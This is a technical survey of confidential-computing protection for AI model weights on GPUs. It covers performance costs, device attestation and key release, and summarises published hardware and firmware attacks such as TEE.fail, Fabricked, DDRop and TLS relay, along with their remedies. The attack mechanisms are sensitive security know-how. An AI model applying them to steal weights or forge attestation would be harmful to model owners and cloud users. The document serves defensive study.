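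The GPU also restricts where its own programs can write. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all other memory. A copy engine can move data out of the region, but encrypts it first. A program therefore can't directly write the weights anywhere the host can read them. But if it copies them into M3, they reach the virtual machine, which has the key to decrypt them.

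The GPU verifies that commands come from the virtual machine, but it has no record of which jobs the model's owner approved. Any software in the virtual machine that can use the driver can submit jobs. The virtual machine's software would have to enforce any limit on who may use a model, or how often.

### From the H100 to Vera Rubin

The main change between generations has been the number of GPUs that can work together under protection. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), a virtual machine could use either one protected Hopper or Blackwell GPU, or eight Hopper GPUs in a mode called Protected PCIe. That mode encrypts traffic between the host and the GPUs but leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Someone who taps NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, could read or change the intermediate results of a model running across them.

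Blackwell closes this gap. NVIDIA states that the B200 and B300 can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

| Hardware | Between host and GPU | Between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 or H200 | Encrypted | No other GPU |
| Eight Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that the next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 will provide a single protected domain across a whole rack, covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. This is the manufacturer's own description, and the independent studies discussed here tested the earlier Hopper and Blackwell cards.

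### Examining a closed system

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined whether the H100 protects everything that crosses the bus. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers but not of its GPU firmware or most of CUDA, the software through which applications use the GPU, so the team had to study those parts from the outside.

The researchers added recording code to the open drivers and replaced a standard encryption library with a version that logged each call from CUDA. They read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile cloud company could, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its software supported only one protected GPU at a time, so the study doesn't cover connections between GPUs.

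To test how well the firewall hides the GPU's registers, the team read the whole 16 MB register range from the host, 4 bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. Without protection, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With protection, 0.02 per cent did, or 1,042 fields. Some registers have to stay readable so that the host can manage the card, but NVIDIA doesn't document what most of them do. The team asks the company to explain why each is necessary.

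### What the host could see and change

The most serious weakness was in the queues through which the driver and the GSP exchange commands. The driver encrypts the commands but leaves the queues' headers and pointers readable in shared memory. An attacker can easily find the queues by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address, because the first entry in the queues' address table is the address of the table itself.

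The host can use the headers to follow the driver's activity and sometimes infer the type of command. It can also change the pointers that determine which command comes next. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker might be able to skip, repeat or reorder commands, but not alter their content. They don't report carrying out such an attack.

The commands for wiping GPU memory are signed but not encrypted. The signal that a wipe has finished is unprotected, apparently because SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt. The host could therefore forge the signal and mislead the driver about whether old data are gone. The firewall would still block the host from reading any data that remained.

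Other leaks were smaller. The team timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could estimate how much data is moving. In the system where the processor and GPU share an address space, the host could redirect SEC2 to a false list of set-up commands, but SEC2 would probably reject them because they lack a valid signature. Reports of memory errors revealed only a counter.

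None of these findings exposes a model's weights, but Gu and colleagues couldn't confirm that the weights are safe in transit, because CUDA handles them and its code is closed. They saw CUDA fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines but couldn't see everything it did with those keys. They acknowledge that their account of how CUDA protects weights, programs and launch settings is therefore informed speculation.

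The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. The paper doesn't mention a reply. It recommends encrypting the queue's headers and pointers as well as the commands, and making transfer times harder to interpret.

### How much speed the protection costs

Published measurements of the performance loss range from almost nothing to more than half. The B200 figures below come from the Blackwell benchmark, written by employees of Confidential.ai. The benchmark ran each test on the same Intel server with protection on and then off. The B300 figures are NVIDIA's own, and the H200 figures come from Schambach and colleagues.

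| GPUs | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | Mostly under 1% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 11 to 13% |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 1.0 to 7.5% |
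| One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, short requests | 35.0 to 62.8% |

The figures from NVIDIA and Confidential.ai agree better than they appear to in the table. NVIDIA measured a loss of 6.3 per cent with 32 simultaneous requests, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The Blackwell benchmark measured losses of 5.2 and 7.0 per cent in two runs with the same request sizes. Its headline figures of 1.5 and 3 per cent are for answers twice as long. The models and cards differ, so the match may be partly luck, but a loss of about 5 per cent is still a reasonable expectation for large models under this kind of load.

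NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, a figure that leaves out its own less favourable results. It also omits the wait for the first token from its table, although it lists this among the measurements it collected. On the H200, protection lengthened that wait by 11.2% to 38.3%.

### Why small pieces of work are expensive

Encryption adds a fixed delay to each operation, however little data it involves. In the benchmark, setting up the encryption took 3 to 6 microseconds per small transfer. Copies of 4 KB moved at 0.13 GB per second, while copies of 64 MB reached 9.64 GB per second. One processor core does the encryption for each GPU, so adding more threads doesn't help.

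Protection adds a similar fixed delay to each program launch on the GPU, about 12 microseconds, raising the launch time from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7. In a test with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, each token-generation step needed about 185 launches. The delays added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, and throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the launches once and submitting them as a single unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, protection made separate launches take 2.41 times as long. Combining them reduced the slowdown to 4 per cent. The estimate of 12 microseconds per launch accounts for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that protection added to the separate launches, so it is a minimum. On a system with eight protected GPUs, the delay per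 launch was about 31 microseconds.

The delay has been measured, but its cause is less certain. The benchmark attributes it to the encrypted commands between the driver and the GSP. But Gu and colleagues found that ordinary CUDA launches happen mostly inside closed software, and the keys they saw that software fetch belong to SEC2 and the copy engines rather than to the GSP.

A different delay explains the loss of 34 to 39 per cent on a single B200. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. Protection forces the GPU to wait until the copy finishes. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removes nearly all of this delay, and NVIDIA used such a fix in its own tests. Standard serving software had not yet adopted it when Confidential.ai ran its benchmark, so a customer who switches on protection without the fix may get much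 worse results than NVIDIA did.

The slowdown shrinks when the card handles more requests at once or longer inputs, because the fixed overhead is spread over more work. On the H200, it fell from 62.8 per cent with one request at a time to 35.0 per cent with 64. NVIDIA's performance losses were 2.0 to 7.5 per cent for inputs of 1,024 tokens and 1.0 to 3.6 per cent for inputs of 8,192.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting NVLink slows it more as traffic between them grows. Encryption reduced the connection's bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent and raised the delay for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt, so throughput falls most when answers are short. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4 per cent of its throughput when it wrote 256 tokens per answer, and 1.1 per cent when it wrote 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the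 loss and kept 94 per cent of the speed.

Loading a model also takes longer. Copies to a protected B200 ran at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. At those speeds, 100 GB of weights would take 10 to 29 seconds to load instead of 2. As with the Huawei card, this matters mainly to a service that often switches models.

### TDISP: letting the GPU into private memory

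Bounce buffers are slow because software has to encrypt the data and copy it an extra time. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard, removes the need for them by letting a confidential virtual machine accept a PCIe device into its protected environment. Under a companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic, so software no longer has to.

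Attaching a GPU involves a trusted manager on the processor's side and another inside the device:

1. The processor's manager uses SPDM to authenticate the GPU and obtain measurements of its firmware.
2. It compares the measurements with its security policy and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision.
3. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the machine's private memory by DMA. The IOMMU confines it to the memory of that machine.
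4. Each packet carries a mark, called the T bit on Intel systems, which identifies it as trusted traffic. The link's hardware encrypts the packet and detects changes to it.

Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. The processor and the GPU must both support the standard, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted packets.

Direct access also makes a faulty GPU more dangerous. A bounce buffer limits the GPU to reading what the virtual machine has sent it, whereas TDISP lets it read private memory that the virtual machine never meant to share, so the security of the whole virtual machine depends partly on the GPU's firmware.

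NVIDIA customers can't use TDISP yet. The company's 2025 white paper describes it, but Hopper and Blackwell both still depend on shared buffers, according to the version 590 driver release notes cited by Gu and colleagues. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. The Blackwell benchmark, from June 2026, also describes TDISP as a future improvement. Without TDISP, a network card can't send data directly to a protected GPU, so transfers between servers have to take a slower route through their processors.

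### ACAI: one owner and one identity

Arm's confidential virtual machines, called realms, need a comparable way to attach a GPU. In *ACAI*, Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues designed one that combines RME-DA, Arm's extension for attaching devices, with PCIe link encryption. The design treats the hypervisor, the secure world and other customers' realms as untrusted.

Arm's basic memory check distinguishes between worlds but not between two customers in the realm world. A hostile hypervisor could exploit this by attaching one GPU to two realms, or by changing the SMMU's tables so that one customer's device can read another's memory. A malicious device could also impersonate a GPU, because every PCIe packet contains an identifier that the sender can set to any value.

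ACAI prevents these attacks with a rule that each device has exactly one owner and an identity that nobody can forge. The secure monitor enforces it when the hypervisor creates a realm:

1. The hypervisor moves the GPU's registers and configuration into the realm's memory, which locks the hypervisor out of them.
2. The monitor checks that the GPU doesn't already belong to another realm and resets it.
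3. The monitor gives the GPU and the processor's end of the PCIe link a unique encryption key.
4. Only then does the monitor read the GPU's configuration and attestation report. The report becomes part of the realm's own report, so a remote customer can check both together.

The key comes before the report so that an attacker can't replace the GPU after the check. A replacement wouldn't have the key, so the processor would discard its packets. Checking for the key also exposes a device that copies the GPU's identifier. The GPU stays with its realm until the hypervisor destroys the realm, which suits cloud companies that rent out a virtual machine and a GPU together.

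Trusted software also keeps the address tables of the realm and its GPU identical, so that both find shared data in the same place, and never lets two devices share a protected page. The monitor takes control of the SMMU, and the hypervisor must request every SMMU change from the monitor. The monitor rejects some requests, including requests to enable a performance feature that lets a device bypass the SMMU's address translation.

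Data then move between the realm and the GPU with one copy and no software encryption, while a bounce buffer needs three copies and two rounds of software encryption. ACAI was still slower than an unprotected system, by an average of 43.5 per cent with a GPU and 12.1 per cent with an FPGA. These figures are estimates from Arm's simulator and an older Arm board, because no processor with Arm's new features was available.

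The GPU was an old GeForce GTX 460 SE running general benchmark programs, so little can be inferred from the results about language models. The GPU had no TEE, and the test system had no PCIe link encryption. Sridhara and colleagues could therefore test how ACAI handles memory, but not the device attestation and link keys that its identity rule depends on. ACAI also relies on the GPU's own TEE to protect data inside the card.

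## Releasing a model's key after attestation

A model's owner can store encrypted weights on a machine that someone else controls, because the weights are useless without their key. The owner keeps the key on a separate server and releases it only to approved hardware running approved software. Model owners rely on this access check more than on any other. It controls where a model can run, but limiting how often it runs requires a licence with a counter.

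### Recording what a device has loaded

Old firmware with a known bug still has a valid manufacturer's signature, so a model's owner also needs measured boot's record of the software a device has loaded.

The record is a running hash. A cryptographic hash function, H, turns a file of any size into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same value. The device starts from zero and adds each file before running it. For three files f₁, f₂ and f₃, it computes:

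R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(f₁))
R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(f₂))
M = H(R₂ ‖ H(f₃))

The final value, M, is the measurement. On AMD's processors it is 48 bytes long, according to *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), a study of an attack on those processors. As a simplified example, a toy rule could multiply the old value by 31, add the new file's hash and keep the last three digits. Suppose the approved files have the hashes 412, 87 and 655.

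| Files loaded | After file 1 | After file 2 | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved files | 412 | 859 | 284 |
| File 2 changed, so its hash is 88 | 412 | 860 | 315 |
| Files 2 and 3 swapped | 412 | 427 | 324 |

Changing a file or the order of the files changes the result. An attacker who has changed file 2 could easily cheat the toy rule by also replacing file 3 with one whose hash is 624, which brings the result back to 284. With a real hash function, finding such a file would take far more computing power than anyone has.

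Each stage records a hash of the next stage before starting it. Modified firmware can therefore record false hashes for the files that load after it, but it can't remove its own hash, which is already in the running value.

### The signed report and the encrypted key

Let K be the key that decrypts the model. The key server releases it like this:

1. The server sends the machine a fresh random number, c, called the challenge.
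2. Software inside the TEE creates a temporary key pair: a public key, p, and a secret key, s, which stays in the TEE.
3. The hardware signs a report with its attestation key, a, for which the manufacturer has issued a certificate. The signature is σ = Sign(a, M ‖ v ‖ c ‖ p), where v is the firmware's version number.
4. The server verifies the signature and the certificate. It checks that c is the number it just sent, that M is on its list of approved measurements, called reference values, and that v is not below the lowest version it accepts.
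5. If everything is correct, the server sends W = Enc(p, K). The software in the TEE recovers K = Dec(s, W) and decrypts the weights.

Many reports have one free field instead of separate places for c and p, so the software fills it with a hash of both.

Suppose the owner has approved only the measurement 284, and the cloud company changes file 2. The card still starts and signs an accurate report with the measurement 315. The signature is valid, but 315 is not on the list, so the server refuses to release the key. The company could try to get around this in several ways, but each would leave it with only the encrypted weights it already had. If it changes the measurement in the report to 284, the signature no longer matches. If it sends a report from before the change, the challenge is wrong. If it forwards a genuine report from another machine with the approved software, only that machine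 has the secret key that opens W.

Releasing the model's key safely depends on the attestation key staying secret, the hardware measuring correctly, and the attestation report coming from the machine that receives the model's key.

### NVIDIA's key broker

NVIDIA publishes a reference design for this kind of key release in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. The design pairs Hopper or Blackwell GPUs with confidential virtual machines on the host. It uses Confidential Containers, open-source software that runs each application managed by Kubernetes in its own small virtual machine with a stripped-down operating system, so that applications don't share the host's kernel.

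When an application needs the model's key, the attestation agent, a program in the application's virtual machine, contacts a key broker outside the machine. The agent gathers the evidence, an attestation service checks it, and the broker then releases the key into the virtual machine's protected memory. The virtual machine also downloads and unpacks the application's files there, so the host never has an unencrypted copy.

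The evidence has to cover both the processor and the GPU. On Intel hosts, it consists of a signed report from the processor, called a quote, and a separate report from the GPU (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The quote contains the virtual machine's measurement. The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode, but it doesn't identify the software that will receive the key.

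The security company CENSUS tested this combination with H100 GPUs on Google's cloud. In *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, it confirms that the basic attestation and isolation work as intended but also reports security shortcomings that need attention.

The design's guarantees don't cover bugs in the approved software, denial of service by the operator or the applications' own network connections.

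NVIDIA recommends the design for companies that want to run someone else's proprietary model on their own premises, where they can physically open the server.

### Who decides what to approve

The model's owner should run the key broker or choose who does, because whoever runs it has the key. If the cloud company ran the broker, it could take the key without attacking anything.

The broker's policy combines information from the hardware manufacturers and the model's owner. NVIDIA supplies the reference values for its GPU firmware, and Intel and AMD announce which firmware versions fix known flaws. The owner builds the virtual machine's software and can calculate its measurement in advance, because the same files always give the same result. The owner can be stricter than the manufacturers, for example by refusing a firmware version they still support, but has to accept their certificates,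 so a manufacturer that certified a false device could defeat the whole check.

The server can't distinguish a legitimate update from tampering. If file 2 in the example changed because of a security fix, the measurement would still be 315 and the server would still refuse to release the key. The owner therefore has to add the new measurement to the list of accepted values before the machines restart. The old value has to stay on the list until every machine has moved, or the service will stop, but it should then be removed so that the host can't go back to the version with the bug.

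For the processor's own firmware, the server can raise the lowest version it accepts. After Google's researchers found a flaw that let an attacker load malicious microcode, AMD issued updates and made the attestation report show whether the fix was active, so customers could check without relying on the cloud company's word. The check works only if old firmware can't report a newer version number, so AMD's design has to protect that number even from an attacker who has taken over the old firmware.

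Revocation prevents only future key releases. Once the TEE has decrypted the weights, removing its measurement from the list doesn't erase them, and the host can keep the machine running indefinitely. An owner who wants the option to withdraw permission has to build this into the approved software, for instance by making it delete the key and the weights unless it passes a new check every few hours. Encrypting the next version of the model with a new key prevents a machine that has only the old key from using that version.

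### TEE.fail: stealing the signing key

The memory bus connects a server's processor to its memory modules. Data on it are encrypted, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone who can watch the encrypted data can still extract secrets. The researchers built their listening device for less than 1,000 dollars from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around 170,000 dollars.

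The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack works because the processor encrypts memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produce the same encrypted value, and an observer can learn to recognise repeated values. Intel's older processors for personal computers didn't have this problem, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel gave up some of the older design's guarantees, including protection against replay.

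Chuang and colleagues used their device on an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. They needed only one signing operation to recover the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. Intel's confidential virtual machines (TDX) and its older protected programs (SGX) both depend on this key. Anyone who has it can sign a report with any measurement on any computer, even one without a TEE. In the notation above, the attacker has a valid substitute for a and can choose M, v, c and p freely, so the key server would encrypt the model's key to the attacker.

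Applications' own secrets pass over the same bus, so replacing the attestation system would not be enough to protect them. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key from a program protected by SGX without using the stolen signing key. On AMD's latest processors, they recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature that hides the encrypted data from the hypervisor. The same method could expose a model's key in memory.

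A month earlier, WireTap had used the same technique on DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 memory in current servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap recovered an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes with similarly cheap equipment. The researchers forged an attestation to join the test version of a blockchain network and received its secret seed. Battering RAM, another DDR4 attack, redirected memory accesses to different addresses instead of only observing them. DDR5's command format prevents this redirection.

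The manufacturers don't plan to fix any of this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its processors aren't meant to protect against physical attacks of this type. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

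### Borrowing a GPU's report

Chuang and colleagues then attacked dstack, software for running applications in Intel's confidential virtual machines, sometimes with an NVIDIA GPU. They ran a language model's chat program without any protection and still passed both the Intel and NVIDIA checks, using a forged Intel quote and a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer.

A fresh challenge doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other computer, whose GPU signs it. The signature proves that a genuine GPU has just signed the challenge, but not which virtual machine is using that GPU. Normally, the virtual machine's measured software links the two by requesting the report from its own GPU and stopping if it doesn't get one. An attacker who can forge the quote can make it appear that this software is running when it isn't.

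The two reports could be linked. If the GPU also signed an identifier for its encrypted session with the virtual machine, and the quote contained the same identifier, a GPU in another computer would no longer pass. ACAI, the Arm design, includes the device's report in the virtual machine's own report. But linking the reports would not have protected a model's key from these attackers. They could have attached a real GPU to an unprotected virtual machine, forged a quote with the right identifier and read the key when it arrived.

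### Approving particular machines

A valid report doesn't reveal whether the processor is in a large data centre or someone's garage, as Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, points out. Anyone with the signing key from just one machine in a garage can attack a server that accepts every genuine processor.

Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a list of individual processors in places that the owner trusts. A key stolen from a processor that isn't on the list would then be useless. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment* (2025) suggests that the unique identifier in Intel's processors could be used for such a list, but warns that manufacturers and cloud companies handle attestation differently. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, so that a client can check that a machine belongs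 to a company with good physical security.

These remedies require some of the trust that attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. The model's owner still doesn't have to trust the cloud company's software or ordinary administrators, but does have to trust the company to keep people from physically tampering with the servers. When a customer runs the model on his own premises, the list doesn't help, because his processor has to be on it.

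### Fabricked: a false measurement with a valid signature

The attack in the Fabricked study doesn't require physical access, only control of the host's hypervisor and UEFI, the motherboard's start-up firmware. A cloud company could therefore carry it out, even though AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted and SEV-SNP is meant to defend against a host that controls them.

AMD's processors contain a small security processor that sets up the protection, in part by preparing a table in main memory that records which virtual machine owns each page. The UEFI firmware configures part of the network that carries data around the chip. Schlüter and colleagues found that malicious firmware could misdirect the security processor's writes, so the table never received its proper contents, but SEV-SNP still reported that it had started successfully.

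The researchers demonstrated two consequences:

- They started a modified virtual machine and made the security processor report the measurement of the original. This worked every time. A key server would have sent the model's key to software that the host had altered.
- They let a virtual machine pass attestation honestly and then switched it into debug mode, in which the host can read all its memory. In 1,006 trials this took 1.59 milliseconds on average, and the virtual machine couldn't detect it.

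The attestation key remained secret throughout. AMD's security processor signed the false measurement, so the signature was valid and revoking the key would have been pointless. The debug attack is a problem even when every attestation report is correct, because a report describes the machine at one moment and the weights stay in memory long afterwards.

Two faults made the attack possible. The security processor didn't check that UEFI had locked the network's settings, and its memory writes followed routing rules that should have applied only to devices. Schlüter and colleagues propose checking or setting the lock before SEV-SNP starts and correcting the routing.

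The researchers informed AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December and published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) the following April. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* confirms that the security processor's firmware lacked a check on the lock and rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. In that score, AMD included a serious effect on integrity but none on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the researchers could read a virtual machine's memory.

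The bulletin also lists the lowest safe version numbers that a key server should accept: 0x1D for EPYC 7003 processors, 0x1C for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 0x5 for the 9005 series. The 7003 series also needs a particular bit set in the report. The cloud company, which is the possible attacker, has to install the update. A model's owner who raises the minimum accepted version doesn't need to know whether the company has installed it, because a machine without the update no longer gets the key.

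Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test Intel's equivalent protection because Intel doesn't document how it works. Google's reviewers found no weakness in it, but they had the same difficulty.

### More attacks on the measurement

Fabricked is one of several related attacks. Its successor, XCA's *Mior* (2026), redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, which again lets the attacker forge valid reports using software alone. XCA, a project site for this line of attacks, also describes BreakFAST, which forges attestation by misusing the security processor's privileges, and Staleus, which tampers with the protected record that contains the measurement.

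Like Fabricked, Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. AMD dated its security-processor fix 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the complete firmware in December, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. Server makers then have to pass it on to their customers. An owner who raises the minimum version as soon as a flaw becomes public may find that no machine qualifies yet, and then have to choose between stopping the service and accepting the risk.

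The DDRop attack, from September 2026, changes the measurement on Intel's processors. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to insert a circuit board that costs less than 200 dollars. The board silently discards some writes to memory (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). The processor then reads an old encrypted value, which still decrypts correctly, and treats it as current.

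The researchers used this to overwrite the launch measurement of a TDX virtual machine, so that a machine under their control could pass as an approved one. TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus, whereas DDRop breaks the integrity of the data on it. A list of approved processors helps only if nobody can open the servers that contain them, even briefly.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

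Customers usually reach a protected model over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic. The client normally uses a certificate to check whose server it has reached, and it uses attestation to check what hardware and software are running there. Both checks must apply to the same machine. Otherwise, a machine in the middle could read a customer's question, pass it to the genuine service and return the correct answer, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out, and the customer wouldn't notice.

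*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) formally analyzes Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, a draft internet standard. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual server certificate. The client can verify that it has reached a machine with the approved software but not who operates that machine, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server.

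Sardar told the standards group in February 2025 that even with perfect attestation, a client could reach a different genuine TEE running the same software. In that case, the attacker still couldn't read the TEE's memory. According to the IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), stealing data requires control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world. TEE.fail and WireTap showed that attackers can obtain such a key cheaply.

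The researchers also found a relay attack, in which the client checks a genuine machine's report but encrypts its data to the attacker. The attacker must first obtain the temporary secret key that the genuine machine uses for TLS. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a record of the flaw in one affected product, getting the key requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sardar (2026) adds that the key could leak through a bug, or because someone outside the TEE supplied it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* says that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped the attack.

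Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' data. Cocos AI describes the finding and the limits of its own design in *TLS and TEEs*. The flaw has a severity rating of 7.5 out of 10. In July 2026, one project archived its vulnerable code and the draft standard's authors withdrew the draft, according to IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026). Edgeless published a security advisory at the end of that month.

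The researchers favour checking attestation after TLS has set up the connection, and tying the evidence to that connection. The client should also keep checking the ordinary server certificate. A unique hardware identifier in the evidence would prevent the connection from being diverted to an unknown machine. TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation*, applies the same approach without changing the TLS service. Its designers tested it on a confidential virtual machine with a processor from the Chinese company Hygon.

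Steve Van Lare, an engineering executive at Anjuna, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the fault is in the connection, not the hardware. He recommends giving a machine its keys only after it has passed attestation. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, which gives him a commercial interest, but his distinction between the connection and the hardware is sound.

These attacks threaten a customer's questions more directly than a model's key, because a question goes to whoever is at the other end of the TLS connection. In the key release described earlier, the server encrypts K to the public key p in the signed report. An attacker who diverts the connection receives the encrypted key W but can't open it without the private key s. A broker that sends K directly over the TLS connection loses this extra protection.

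### Signing key, measurement or link

| Failure | What it breaks | Access the attacker needs | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, TEE.fail | Signing key | One server's hardware and operating system | Approve individual processors in secure places |
| Fabricked, Mior | Measurement | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Firmware update and a higher minimum version |
| DDRop | Measurement | Host software and brief physical access | Physical security |
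| Borrowed GPU report | Link between GPU and virtual machine | A forged processor report and a genuine GPU elsewhere | Reports that refer to each other, and a secure processor key |
| Diversion | Link between report and intended server | The network and one machine's attestation key | Server certificate and hardware identifier |
| Relay | Link between report and connection | The genuine machine's temporary TLS key | Evidence tied to the current connection |

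A stolen signing key does the most damage, because the thief can use it from any computer and invent every other value in the report. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only if it learns of the theft, and the machine that TEE.fail attacked still had fully trusted status. An attacker can falsify measurements only on machines they control, and on AMD's processors a firmware update can correct the problem. Failures of the link are the easiest to repair, since developers can change the protocol without waiting for a new chip.

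An owner whose model runs in a reputable data centre can protect against most of these attacks by keeping a list of approved processors and an up-to-date minimum version. There is no comparable defence when the customer keeps the server. The customer can buy the equipment for TEE.fail for less than 1,000 dollars, which may be a small fraction of what the weights are worth.

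## Approving single jobs and licensing the use of a card

A key server cannot control the jobs that run after it releases a model's key. If an attacker takes over the approved software, or a bug corrupts it, the software can change one address in a job or send the same job a thousand times.

A gate in front of the accelerator can close this gap by requiring a separate approval for every job. A coarser method is to license the card for a set amount of computation, after which the card stops working. Security researchers designed job approval to guard against the host's operating system. Licensing proposals come mostly from people who work on export controls and AI regulation, and who want to restrain the card's owner.

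### How two approved jobs can make an unapproved one

El-Hadedy's WADJET studies a small accelerator on which a job is a list of twelve register writes. The host's software can combine writes from different approved jobs, so it is not enough to attach a message authentication code to each write and have hardware check it on arrival.

Suppose an accelerator serves two customers, Anna and Ben, with the same model. An authority has approved one job for each of them and numbered the writes from 1 to 24:

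| Writes sent | Input | Output | Sizes, settings, start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's job: 1 to 12 | Anna's question | Anna's buffer | The same in both jobs |
| Ben's job: 13 to 24 | Ben's question | Ben's buffer | The same in both jobs |
| Mixture: 1 to 4, then 17 to 24 | Anna's question | Ben's buffer | The same in both jobs |

The mixture sends Anna's answer to Ben, even though the authority approved all twelve writes in it. The numbers don't prevent this if the hardware only requires each one to be higher than the last, because 17 is higher than 4. If the hardware requires consecutive numbers, it rejects write 17 and the job never starts, but Anna's first four writes are already in the registers.

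El-Hadedy tried this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs, cutting each pair at all 11 possible points. With a check on each write, the simulated accelerator started 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts in a configuration that nobody had approved. The other 3,000 were harmless only because the last few writes are the same in every job, so a cut there reproduces the first job.

ShEF and Salus, two designs for programmable chips in the cloud, check register messages one at a time, and ccAI checks packets on the bus the same way. El-Hadedy applied the rules described in the ShEF and Salus papers without attacking either system, so his result shows a weakness in those rules but does not demonstrate a working exploit.

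### Sealing the whole job

In WADJET, a separate authority decides which jobs may run. It shares a secret key with the gate, and the host's operating system, drivers and applications never have this key. An approved job goes through these steps:

1. The authority writes out the full list of register writes and gives the job a sequence number. It encrypts the list with Ascon-AEAD128, a compact cipher that NIST standardised in 2025, and adds a tag, an authentication code that covers both the list and the number.
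2. The host's software copies the sealed job into the gate. It can delay or drop the job but can't read or edit it.
3. The gate decrypts the list into an internal buffer. Nothing in this buffer can reach the accelerator until the gate has verified the tag.
4. The gate compares the sequence number with the highest one it has accepted so far, and rejects the job unless the new number is higher.
5. The gate stores the new number and then performs the writes itself, with the start command last.

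If the stored number is 57, job 58 runs once. The gate then refuses a second copy because 58 is no longer higher than the stored number. A single 64-bit register is enough for the gate to reject every approval that has already been used. However, jobs must be submitted in order. If the host submits job 60 before job 59, job 59 can never run. A device that serves several independent streams of jobs would need a register for each stream.

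The gate stores the number first, so a failure halfway through uses up the approval. If it stored the number later, a host that could cause bus errors might get a second attempt with the same job. The start command comes last, so the accelerator doesn't run after such a failure.

A reset clears the record of used approvals. To stop those approvals from being used again, each trusted restart loads a new key, and jobs that the authority sealed under the old key fail the tag check.

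### Testing the gate

El-Hadedy built the gate on a Zynq-7020, a chip that combines an Arm processor with programmable logic, and ran the matrix multiplications of a 30-layer language model 100 times. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. He then changed the tag, one of the addresses, the sizes or the control settings of sealed jobs, and the gate released none of the 12,600 altered versions. It also refused all 2,100 jobs he sent a second time. After each of these 14,700 refusals, it accepted a fresh approved job without a restart, so an attacker can't jam the accelerator by sending bad jobs.

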